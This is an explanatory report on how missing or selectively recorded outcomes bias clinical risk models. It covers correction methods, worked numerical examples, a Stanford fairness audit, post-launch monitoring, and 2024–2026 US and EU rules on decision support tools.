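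*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) extends the idea to labels that measure the wrong thing by replacing some recorded outcomes with decisions that experts agree on.

Like the similar proposal described earlier, this method is dangerous for an undertested group. Suppose 1,000 women come to the hospital with nausea and jaw pain, 100 of them are having a heart attack, and doctors test 30. The method labels the other 970 as healthy, including about 97 who are ill. DCEM would instead use the 30 results to estimate that about 10% of the rest are ill. That estimate would be rough, because only about three of the results would be positive. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledged the risk of shared misconceptions but left it to later work. A hospital could use the method safely where a hard rule explains the agreement, such as not testing men for pregnancy.

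A more cautious option is to score only patients who resemble those with recorded outcomes. In *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues (2024) train one network to identify these patients and another to predict risk only for them. On synthetic and partly synthetic data, this approach outperformed methods that reweight the training patients. The researchers intended it for studies that lost a small share of patients to follow-up. When doctors test selectively, the patients without a score could be mostly from one group. If doctors test 30% of patients in group A and 5% of similar patients in group B, a system that scores only patients with at least a 10% chance of being tested will score everyone in A and nobody in B.

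### Leaving out inputs

Developers can stop a model from learning some of the label's errors by leaving out some inputs, without inferring any missing outcomes. They usually give the model every input they have, because more information improves predictions of the label. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* proves that this can make predictions of the target worse.

In this invented example, a model predicts spending as a proxy for need. All the patients have two chronic conditions on record, and half of them live near the hospital.

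| | Near the hospital | Far from it |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded conditions | 2 | 2 |
| True conditions next year | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Spending next year | $5,000 | $4,000 |

Patients who live far away see doctors less often, so two recorded conditions are a sign of more illness in them than in patients who live nearby. They also spend less on care. A model that uses distance predicts spending of $5,000 for the nearby patients and $4,000 for the distant ones, so it ranks the healthier group first. Without distance, the model predicts $4,500 for both groups, which at least doesn't rank the healthier patients above the sicker ones.

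The rule is to leave out an input Z if, among patients alike on the other inputs X, it goes up with the label and down with the target, or the reverse:

sign of Cov(Y, Z | X) = −sign of Cov(Y′, Z | X),

where Y is the target and Y′ the label. Leaving Z out then lowers the average squared error on the target, provided that the model's prediction is linear in Z. If the label differs from the target only by random noise that has nothing to do with the inputs, this never happens and more inputs are better.

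Developers can calculate a feature's covariance with the label from the training data, but not its covariance with the target, which they haven't measured. True measurements for a few hundred patients may be enough to tell the sign of the second covariance. Without them, developers have to guess it. In a test on 25,918 felony arrests, with simulated reoffending as the target, leaving out the neighbourhood improved the model under some assumptions about how neighbourhood relates to crime and made it worse under others.

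The paper's health example uses a synthetic copy of the care-management data. One model predicted future cost from 150 inputs. A second predicted it from the 128 that remained after past spending, age, sex and race were removed. For every programme size, the smaller model enrolled more Black patients and more people who went on to have at least three chronic conditions. Spending and demographics were dropped together, so the comparison doesn't show which of them made the larger model worse. It also measured need by recorded conditions, which undercount illness in patients with poor access to care.

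### Whether to use race as an input

Race is the most disputed input, and much of the dispute started with formulas that adjust test results by race. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes a kidney function equation that raised Black patients' results by about 16%, on the conjecture that Black Americans have more muscle. The higher results made their kidneys look healthier, which delayed diagnosis and eligibility for transplants. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that medical societies have been dropping such adjustments. In 2023, for example, a panel appointed by the American Thoracic Society decided against considering race and ethnicity when interpreting lung function.

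The case for keeping race as a predictor is that data quality differs between racial groups. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) predicted the ten-year risk of colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults from the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. A family history of the disease is a known risk factor. Only 5.9% of Black participants reported one, compared with 8.4% of White participants, although Black participants had slightly more cancer. Black participants were also more likely not to know their family history.

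Reported family history was associated with 74% higher odds of cancer in White participants but was not associated with cancer in Black participants. The model that ignored race gave family history the same weight for everyone. It underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. Adding race and letting the weight on family history differ by race improved calibration in both groups. Black participants rose from 66.1% to 74.4% of the half of people with the highest predicted risk. The AUC barely changed, rising from 0.608 to 0.611 in Black participants.

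Missed family histories probably explain only part of the smaller apparent effect of family history in Black participants. Suppose a true family history raises risk by 74% in both groups. Missed histories alone could then reduce the apparent effect in Black participants to 29%, the top of its confidence interval, only if nearly half of those with no recorded history actually had one. Some reported histories may also be wrong, and race may stand in for differences in screening or environment. Zink and colleagues found similar results after adjusting for income, education and insurance. Whatever the cause, the scores without race were too low for Black participants.

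The two sides often describe different faults in the data. Including race helps when an input is less reliable for one group and the label is about equally good for both. Zink and colleagues combined surveys, state cancer registries and death records, so their label was more complete than one hospital's would be. If the label itself misses more disease in one group, a model that uses race learns to underestimate risk more for that group. In the earlier feedback-loop example, where both groups had a true risk of 20%, a model that could tell them apart predicted 18% for group A and 12% for group B, because doctors tested B less. If the groups are the same size and have the same features, a model that can't tell them apart predicts 15% for both, which is still too low.

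Deleting the race field doesn't guarantee that second result. *When algorithms infer gender* describes Gichoya and colleagues' finding that neural networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from medical images, even cropped or degraded ones, though doctors can't. In *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence*, Abdalla, James and colleagues (2026) analyse four ways race can enter a model: as an input, through lab values that already contain a race adjustment, through proxies, and through separate models for each race. They argue that the obvious fix fails in all four cases, often because past adjustments remain in the data.

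Developers can also replace race with the characteristics it stands in for. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) sets out a procedure for this and applies it to lung function, using data from 156,526 healthy British adults and 3,367 Americans. The procedure looks for individual characteristics that account for the average differences between races, builds equations from them without race, and compares those with the race-adjusted equations in new data. This would work poorly in the cancer example, because no measured characteristic shows how reliable a patient's family history is.

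A developer who has a good measure of the target, even if only in a small random sample, should fit the model with and without race and compare the two versions' calibration by group on that measure. Comparing them on the training label would nearly always favour the version with race, even when including race does harm.

### Forcing equal error rates

Most methods sold as fairness corrections leave the inputs and labels alone and push the groups' results together. They do so at three stages.

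*Reweighting* assigns each patient a weight before the model is trained. Suppose each of two groups has 1,000 patients, with 100 recorded as ill in group A and 60 in group B. If illness had nothing to do with group, there would be 80 in each. The developer counts each ill patient in A as 80/100 = 0.8 and each ill patient in B as 80/60 = 1.33, and adjusts the healthy patients in the same way. If doctors missed 40 cases in group B, this restores the balance between the groups, but the missed patients may have had different symptoms from the 60 who were given more weight. If group B is in fact healthier, the weights remove a real difference from the training data.

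*Adversarial training* changes the training itself. One network is trained to predict the outcome, and a second is trained to infer each patient's group from those predictions. The software penalises the first network whenever the second infers the group correctly, so the first learns to make predictions that reveal less about group.

*Group thresholds* are set after training. The hospital keeps the model and picks a separate alert threshold for each group, for example the one at which that group reaches 80% sensitivity. This is easy to do and undo, and everyone can see which patients it affects.

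In *Build fair machine learning models to predict adverse outcomes for heart failure*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2026) used one method from each stage. They predicted readmission or death within six months for 6,207 heart failure patients at University of Florida Health. In the 1,417 patients whose hearts still pumped a normal share of their blood, the model missed Black patients 0.78 times as often as White patients. A method that makes the distributions of the inputs more alike across groups moved the ratio to 0.87. In the other 4,790 patients, the model missed Hispanic patients 1.22 times as often as White patients, and adversarial training moved the ratio to 0.99.

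These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. A ratio of 0.78 could mean that the model missed 31% of Black patients and 40% of White patients. The ratio would then rise to 0.87 if the model missed fewer White patients (36%) or more Black patients (35%), and only the first change is an improvement. The test set for the smaller group of patients had only about 280 people, and the AUCs before correction were around 0.60 and 0.64. The published shares of racial and ethnic groups add up to 126%, so it isn't clear who was in which group.

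FairSelect, a toolkit by Souligne and colleagues, combines 12 corrections with seven kinds of model. The corrections mostly worked on synthetic patients, where each dataset had a planted bias that suited one of them. Using one correction reduced the gap in equalised odds, which combines differences in sensitivity and false positive rate, by 0.018 on average. Using several reduced it by 0.033 but lowered AUC by 0.013.

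Then they predicted strokes within two years in 11,160 real patients with atrial fibrillation, testing on patients from different states and later years.

| | Runs that reduced the gap | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| One correction | 22.3% | +0.072 |
| Several corrections | 26.2% | +0.163 |

About three quarters of the attempts failed to reduce the gap, and the average attempt widened it. Choosing a different kind of model reduced the gap more than most corrections did. Before any correction, a random forest had a gap of 0.063 and an AUC of 0.824, while another tree-based method, LightGBM, had a gap of 0.360 and an AUC of 0.826.

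The best combination, a random forest with reweighting and balanced sampling of the groups, cut the gap to 0.014 with an AUC of 0.813. Part of its success is probably luck, because it was selected from a large number of runs and the test patients had only about 350 strokes across four groups defined by race and sex. A hospital should confirm any model selected this way on patients whose data were not used in the selection.

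### Equal errors on a faulty label

The stroke and heart failure studies both judged success by recorded outcomes. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed deaths outside the health system. If records are less complete for one group, a correction can appear to succeed in the recorded data while widening the true gap between groups.

As in the earlier example of equal sensitivity on recorded diagnoses, each group has 100 sick patients, of whom doctors have diagnosed 90 in group A and 60 in group B. Here the 60 diagnosed patients in group B are the most obvious cases, so the model finds them more easily.

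| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed patients flagged | 72 of 90 | 57 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Undiagnosed patients flagged | 2 of 10 | 10 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Sensitivity on record | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| True sensitivity | 74% | 67% | 54% |

The model's recorded sensitivity is 15 points higher for group B than for group A. The hospital raises B's alert threshold until recorded sensitivity is 80% in both groups. But the model's true sensitivity was already 7 points lower for B, and the correction widens that gap to 20 points. Lowering A's threshold instead would help group A, but it would also widen the gap.

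In the heart failure study, too, the recorded gap favoured the group that tends to have worse access to care. The Florida records may be equally complete for both groups, so this doesn't show that the correction did harm, but someone should check the records before a hospital makes its model less sensitive for Black patients.

If a hospital wants equal error rates, it can set the thresholds using estimates that include untested patients, ideally from a random sample. In the example, the auditor would then see true sensitivities of 74% and 67% and lower B's threshold instead of raising it.

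### When the model decides whose outcome anyone sees

The problem gets worse if the hospital retrains a model whose alerts determine who gets tested. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study this kind of feedback loop in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, mostly with loans in mind. They prove that equal results among people with observed outcomes don't guarantee equal results overall. If the hospital tests only the patients the model flags, then the model has flagged every patient with a known illness. Recorded sensitivity is therefore 100% in every group, and an algorithm designed to equalize it makes no correction, even if true sensitivity differs between groups.

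Filling in the missing outcomes with predictions helps only if the predictions are about right in each group. The error in a group's estimated illness rate is r × ε, where r is the untested share of the group and ε is the average error in the predictions for untested patients. Suppose 12% of both groups are ill, the hospital tests 20% of each, and those tests find two thirds of the ill patients, or 8% of the group. If the predictions are right for group A but 2.5 points too low for untested patients in group B, B's estimated illness rate is 12% − 0.8 × 2.5% = 10%. Estimated sensitivity is then 67% in A and 80% in B, although true sensitivity is 67% in both. An algorithm adjusted to equalise the estimates would flag fewer ill people in B.

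Their algorithm, SELLF, therefore limits both the estimated gap and the likely error in that estimate. It limits the error by sometimes accepting people it would otherwise reject, so that their outcomes can be observed. In a lending simulation, the true gap in sensitivity was 0.03 with SELLF, 0.05 with an algorithm that had access to everyone's outcomes, and between 0.30 and 0.41 with four algorithms that used only accepted applicants' outcomes.

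Fairness cost the lender money. From a starting balance of 1,000, the average balance was 1,246 with SELLF and 1,625 with an algorithm that optimized only for profit. In a simulation of school admissions, no algorithm reduced the gap below the target of 0.05.

All three test environments combined real data with simulated behaviour, and none was medical. Valdrighi and colleagues also note that learning through live decisions may be unworkable where the stakes are high. A hospital could collect the outcomes that SELLF depends on by testing some unflagged patients at random, as described earlier, without withholding tests from anyone who looks ill.

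### What each correction needs

| Correction | Main assumption | Data needed | How failure shows | Best test so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infer results from similar tested patients (DCEM) | The record explains who got a test | Features, group, who was tested, results | Random tests find more or less illness than predicted | Real sepsis patients with known outcomes and simulated testing |
| Add a known disease rate | The rate is right, and some features affect testing only through risk | The same, plus an outside estimate of the rate | Risk follows an implausible pattern, such as falling with age | Later cancers in women who really went untested |
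| Trust doctors who agree | Doctors are right when nearly all decide against a test | Many decisions about similar patients | Patients labelled healthy turn out to be ill | Real hotline calls with partly simulated outcomes |
| Give unfamiliar patients no score | The record shows which patients are familiar | Features and who has an outcome | One group gets far fewer scores | Synthetic and partly synthetic data |
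| Leave out an input | The input relates to label and target in opposite ways | A small sample with the target, or a defensible guess | Predictions of the target get worse | Synthetic copy of real patient records |
| Use race as an input | The label is about equally complete in each group | Race and a well-measured outcome | Scores fall for an undertested group | Real patients, with cancers from surveys, registries and death records |
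| Force equal error rates | Labels are equally accurate in each group | Recorded outcomes by group | The gap stays or grows in a random sample of patients | Real patients, judged only on recorded outcomes |
| Control the gap over time (SELLF) | Everyone has some chance of an observed outcome | Repeated decisions, some of them random | The estimated gap is small but random tests find a large one | Simulated loans, bail and school admissions |

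## Running the audit in a hospital and what the law requires

In 2023, 65% of US hospitals used AI or predictive models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had evaluated accuracy on their own patients and 44% had evaluated bias. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues published these figures in *Health Affairs* in January 2025, based on a survey of more than 2,400 hospitals.

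Hospitals were more likely to evaluate their models if they had built their own or had higher profit margins. But nearly 80% of hospitals got models from their health-record vendor, and 24% got them only from that vendor. The hospitals with the least capacity to run an audit therefore depend most on the vendor's testing.

That testing may not report results separately for each patient group. Epic's Deterioration Index, which warns that a patient is getting worse, has spread to hundreds of hospitals since 2017. According to *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd and colleagues, 2023), Epic doesn't report the index's performance by race, ethnicity, age or sex. In the eight Midwestern hospitals studied, measures of bias were 14% worse for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, and 19% worse for patients who chose not to disclose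 their ethnicity.

### An audit at Stanford

*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually full account of what an audit involves. Stanford's doctors wanted to know which patients to approach for advance care planning, a conversation about the care a person wants near the end of life. They had two models to choose from. Epic's End-of-Life Index uses 46 inputs to predict death within 12 months. Stanford's own model uses 13,189 inputs to predict death in 3 to 12 months, but only for patients in hospital.

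Waiting to see who died would have delayed the audit too long, so the team asked patients' own clinicians whether they would be surprised if the patient died within a year (two years in primary care). A "no" counted as a positive label. In primary care, the team randomly chose up to five recent patients for each of 79 clinicians, offered the clinicians chocolates for replying, and got answers for 89% of the 386 patients.

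This design avoids most of the selective labels problem, because a patient's label doesn't depend on anyone having ordered a test. But the label is a clinician's opinion. A review that Lu and colleagues cite found that the surprise question identified from 12% to 93% of the patients who later died, depending on the study.

| Setting | Model | Patients or stays | Flagged | Sensitivity | Flagged with a positive label |
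|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | Epic, low threshold | 338 | 9% | 37% | 83% |
| Cancer ward | Epic, high threshold | 150 | 21% | 27% | 88% |
| Cancer ward | Stanford | 114 | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| General medical wards | Epic, high threshold | 305 | 11% | 20% | 76% |
| General medical wards | Stanford | 225 | 38% | 69% | 80% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Epic's model. Doctors could see the Stanford model's flag when they answered, and one of the two cancer doctors sometimes consulted it. In primary care, Epic's model predicted only about a quarter as many deaths as the clinicians' answers implied. Some of that shortfall is inevitable because the model covers one year and the doctors were asked about two. Doctors can also say that a patient's death wouldn't surprise them without predicting that the patient will die.

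The team found no difference in performance by sex. But on the cancer ward, Epic's model flagged only 2 of 22 positive cases among Hispanic or Latino patients whose records listed their race as "Other", and none of the 13 positive cases among the men in that group. An audit by sex alone would have missed this. With so few cases, the exact 95% confidence interval for 2 out of 22 runs from about 1% to 29%, which just includes the 27% of positive cases flagged across the whole ward.

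Lu and colleagues considered whether the model underrated these patients' risk of dying or the clinicians overrated it. They lean towards the first explanation, because clinicians on that ward gave positive labels about equally often across groups. This supports the first explanation only if the groups had similar risks. On the general medical wards, clinicians gave a positive label to 18% of patients in the same Hispanic group, compared with 44% of all patients. Those patients may have been younger or less ill, or their doctors may have been slower to see that they were dying.

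### Time, access and demographic data

The audit took an average of 115 person-hours per setting, over 8 to 10 months. Processing and analysing data took 48 of those hours, and the clinicians spent about 9 on their answers. Lu and colleagues estimate that a repeat would take about 75 hours, since much of the original time went on rewriting code and drafts.

The team spent most of the calendar time waiting for replies and arranging access. An employee with special privileges had to extract Epic's scores, and several IT departments had to coordinate to produce lists of each doctor's patients. When the team linked the labels to scores and demographic records, it lost about a quarter of the hospital labels for Epic's model and 44% to 45% for Stanford's. If the lost patients differed from the others, the error rates could be wrong.

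After seeing the results, clinicians and programme leaders filled in a survey on barriers to routine audits. Eight of the ten respondents named poor demographic data, and five named lack of access to data. All ten said that performance by group would affect whether they used a model. This is weak evidence of what other hospital leaders would do, because the respondents co-wrote the study.

Errors in recorded race make an audit less likely to find a disparity. Suppose a model catches 80% of ill patients in group A and 60% in group B, the groups have equal numbers of ill patients, and a random fifth of the patients in each group are recorded as belonging to the other. Measured sensitivity is then 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76% in A and 64% in B. The measured gap is 12 points instead of 20, and a larger sample wouldn't correct the error.

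Race is often missing from health records altogether, and an auditor who used a language model to infer it from clinical notes would add errors that vary with the care a patient received. UHN's *Building Fairer AI for Health Care* describes a 2026 study in which Toronto researchers tested how well language models could predict race from such notes. They traced many of the differences in performance between groups to how clinicians had written the notes.

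It is better to ask patients their race and ethnicity directly, check a sample of records against their answers, and report results for patients with no recorded race as a separate group. The Deterioration Index study found a poor result for patients who withheld their ethnicity, which is a good reason not to drop patients with missing data from the audit.

### Following patients after the alert

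Accurate predictions don't guarantee equal care, since staff may respond to alerts differently for different patients. *Evaluating sociodemographic bias in a deployed machine-learned patient deterioration model* (Colacci and colleagues, 2025) examined this for CHARTwatch, the Toronto early-warning model whose retraining an earlier section described. The model predicts death in hospital or transfer to intensive care, and a high-risk alert starts a standard set of steps for reassessing the patient.

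The researchers compared patients from before the launch with patients from late 2020 to mid-2022, when the model was running. They also used the model to score the earlier patients retrospectively, so that they could compare high-risk patients in both periods. They then examined the model's errors, the care that followed, and the outcomes in each group.

Sensitivity varied little by age, sex, homelessness or type of neighbourhood. Specificity was lower in the oldest patients, who therefore had more false alarms. After the launch, staff recorded vital signs more often in every group and prescribed more antibiotics.

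The biggest change was among homeless patients. The share with a new code status order, which records whether a patient wants resuscitation, rose from 2.7% to 27.5%. It didn't change significantly among other patients. The alerts may have prompted conversations that doctors had neglected to have with homeless patients. The count doesn't show what those patients chose or whether they felt pressured, so a hospital that saw such a jump should read some of the charts.

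Overall, deaths outside palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6% of patients. The researchers found no significant change within any single group after correcting for multiple comparisons, but deaths were too rare for this to be reassuring. They had no usable data on individual patients' race, so they relied on the racial makeup of patients' neighbourhoods. They also had no data on how clinicians responded to each alert.

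A before-and-after comparison can't separate the model's effect from everything else that changed in a hospital during the pandemic. The main evaluation of CHARTwatch, described in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, had a better design because it compared 13,649 general medicine admissions with 8,470 admissions to specialty units that had no alerts. An auditor could make the same kind of comparison for each patient group if the hospital launches the model on some wards before others.

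CHARTwatch's label has a weakness too, because transfer to intensive care depends on whom doctors choose to treat.

### What an audit report should state about labels

Readers of an audit need to know how much of it rests on observed outcomes. The section on counting outcomes used an invented model that predicts heart attacks in emergency patients, and the table shows what an audit report could state for that model. The last two rows add new invented figures.

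| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Heart attack within 30 days |
| Label | Positive troponin test in this hospital's records within 30 days |
| What has to happen first | The patient comes here and a clinician orders the test |
| Scored patients with a result | 30% of group A, 20% of group B |
| Untested patients | The developers counted them as healthy; the auditors estimated their risk |
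| Assumption | Untested patients have 0.5 to 1 times the risk of tested patients with the same record |
| Patients whom doctors almost never test | Under 30 with no chest pain: 600 in group A, 900 in group B. Left out of the estimates |
| Outcomes elsewhere | Not recorded. 85% of group A and 70% of group B live in the county |

An audit should report every error rate with the population it describes. "Sensitivity was 91%" is a different finding from "sensitivity was 91% among patients whom a doctor tested," and usually only the second is true. Lu and colleagues also recommend printing the counts behind each percentage, so readers see 2 out of 22 and not just 9%.

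*Equiflow* (Ellen, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) presents free software for tracking how the makeup of a study population changes as researchers exclude patients. General checklists help auditors find where bias could enter. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* applies one to four common readmission models and finds several ways they could perform unequally. Hospitals had used these models for over a decade with little or no scrutiny for bias.

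### Monitoring a model that affects testing

An audit before launch uses outcomes recorded before the model could influence doctors. After launch, a doctor may decide not to order a test because the model gave a low score, which starts the feedback loop described earlier. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* explains a version of this for sepsis. Some models give a patient a low score because the patient has had few tests. The doctor is reassured by the score and waits to order more, so the record still lacks those results.

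If doctors test fewer unflagged patients after a model's launch, the usual monitoring report can show higher sensitivity even though the model hasn't changed. Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients in a group, and 80 of the flagged patients and 40 of the other 800 are ill. Its true sensitivity is 80/120, or 67%. Before launch, doctors test all the flagged patients and a random 20% of the others, so they find 8 of the 40 ill patients the model missed, and recorded sensitivity is 80/88, or 91%. After launch, they still test all the flagged patients but only 5% of the others. They find 2 of the 40, and recorded sensitivity rises to 80/82, or 98%.

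The testing rate gives an earlier warning. In this example, tests on unflagged patients fall from 160 to 40, a drop that a hospital could notice within weeks. The hospital should track this rate separately for each group, because if testing fell in only one group, the model would seem to improve most for that group.

The hospital should also save every score with its time, the threshold in force and whether staff saw the alert. Without this history, nobody can tell which tests the model prompted. The most reliable safeguard is to keep testing a small random sample of unflagged patients, at least where the test is safe, and to use the results for monitoring and retraining.

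A hospital should also repeat the audit whenever it changes the threshold, the lab test or the population it scores. In the Stanford audit, the same Epic model had a sensitivity of 37% in one setting and 20% in another, with different thresholds and patients.

### The US rule on decision support tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) notes that this includes any provider that takes Medicare payments. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied the ban to algorithms in a 2024 regulation, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*. It forbids hospitals to discriminate through such tools and adds two duties:

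- to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability
- to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from using each of those tools.

The two duties have applied since 1 May 2025, according to *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated but unofficial online edition of its regulations. They cover any tool, "automated or non-automated", that supports clinical decisions, so printed scoring sheets and neural networks both count. In June 2026, HHS told hospitals that a federal court had struck down parts of the wider regulation on gender identity, but the notice concerns the definition of sex discrimination, not the duties on tools.

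The duty to identify tools depends on a model's inputs, so it may not cover a model whose label is biased. The care-management score that predicted cost used age and sex but not race. A hospital would have to identify it today because of those inputs, though they were unrelated to the problem with its label. A model that used only lab values and past spending could have the same label bias without triggering the duty. The general ban would still apply, but a hospital could easily overlook the model.

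The regulation doesn't require an audit or define "reasonable efforts" by any error measure. It also doesn't mention labels, untested patients or missing outcomes. A hospital could list its tools, compare error rates calculated from its records and reasonably believe it had complied, even if those records missed half the cases of a disease in one group.

### The end of disparate-impact liability for race

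A policy has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. Most disparities in this field are of this kind, because developers don't intend to miss illness in Black patients. On 23 July 2026, HHS announced a final rule, effective immediately, that ends liability for disparate impact under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin.

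According to LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, HHS removed a provision that banned "criteria or methods of administration" that have a discriminatory effect. A score that ranks sicker Black patients below healthier White ones would have fitted that description well. HHS also removed a provision that allowed hospitals to give special consideration to race to reach groups they weren't serving adequately.

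The change also affects the Section 1557 rule, which takes its specific prohibitions from older civil rights regulations. For race, these are the Title VI regulations that HHS has now cut back, so the rule no longer includes their ban on discriminatory effects. It is uncertain whether the rule's own general ban on discrimination still covers unintended racial disparities. That ban doesn't mention intent, and under the rule, the borrowed prohibitions don't limit it. But the underlying statute bans discrimination on the grounds that Title VI prohibits, and HHS now interprets Title VI as covering only intentional discrimination. Enforcement against a hospital for an unintended racial disparity therefore seems unlikely.

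The July rule did not change the regulations on sex, age or disability. As a result, a hospital may face more legal risk from a model that misses heart attacks in women than from one that misses them in Black patients, even if the two errors have the same cause.

In an investigation, HHS will still consider statistics showing a racial disparity, along with other evidence of intent. A hospital that found a large gap, recorded it and did nothing would be in a worse position than one that acted. Some hospitals may avoid audits for this reason, but that would not make patients safer or fulfill the duty to reduce risk.

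The rule also affects the choice of correction. Setting a lower alert threshold for Black patients deliberately treats people differently by race, so a hospital would need legal advice first. Replacing a biased label, or testing a random sample of all unflagged patients, applies the same procedure to everyone and carries much less legal risk.

### What vendors have to disclose

Hospitals can't check a label if the vendor won't reveal what it is. The federal HTI-1 rule addressed part of this problem through the certification programme for health-record software. It required developers that included predictive tools in certified software to give users enough technical information to judge whether the tools were fair, valid, effective and safe, according to the law firm Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

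From January 2025 this meant 31 "source attributes", a set often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists their subjects, including the tool's intended population, known risks, training data, validation and maintenance. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds the use of demographic data and descriptions of the training and test data. A vendor could have chosen to describe the label there, but neither list includes how the vendor defined the outcome, how many patients in each group had a recorded outcome, or how the vendor treated patients without one.

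The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the programme, then proposed to drop the model cards. Its proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (HTI-5), would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 criteria. The law firm Reed Smith reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

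ONC's final HTI-5 rule was published on 28 October 2026. It cut only 14 criteria, but Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that model cards were among the requirements it eliminated. Most changes take effect on 27 December and the rest on 1 January 2027, so the old requirements are formally still in force in early December 2026.

Hospitals will still have a duty to identify tools that use demographic inputs, but vendors will no longer have to tell them which tools do. Hospitals will have to require this disclosure in their contracts. The contract should cover the inputs, the exact definition of the label, the share of training patients in each group with an observed outcome, and how the developers handled patients without one. It should also give the hospital the right to extract raw scores, which required special access at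 Stanford.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to regulating labels. An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside assessment before sale. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to manage how they label their data, state what they assume the data measure, examine the data for bias and identify gaps.

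A developer that counted untested patients as healthy would have trouble meeting those duties without explaining the choice. But Article 10 doesn't set a minimum share of patients with an observed outcome or require developers to compare testing rates between groups. It also doesn't yet apply to medical devices. It was originally due to apply to them from August 2027, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025.
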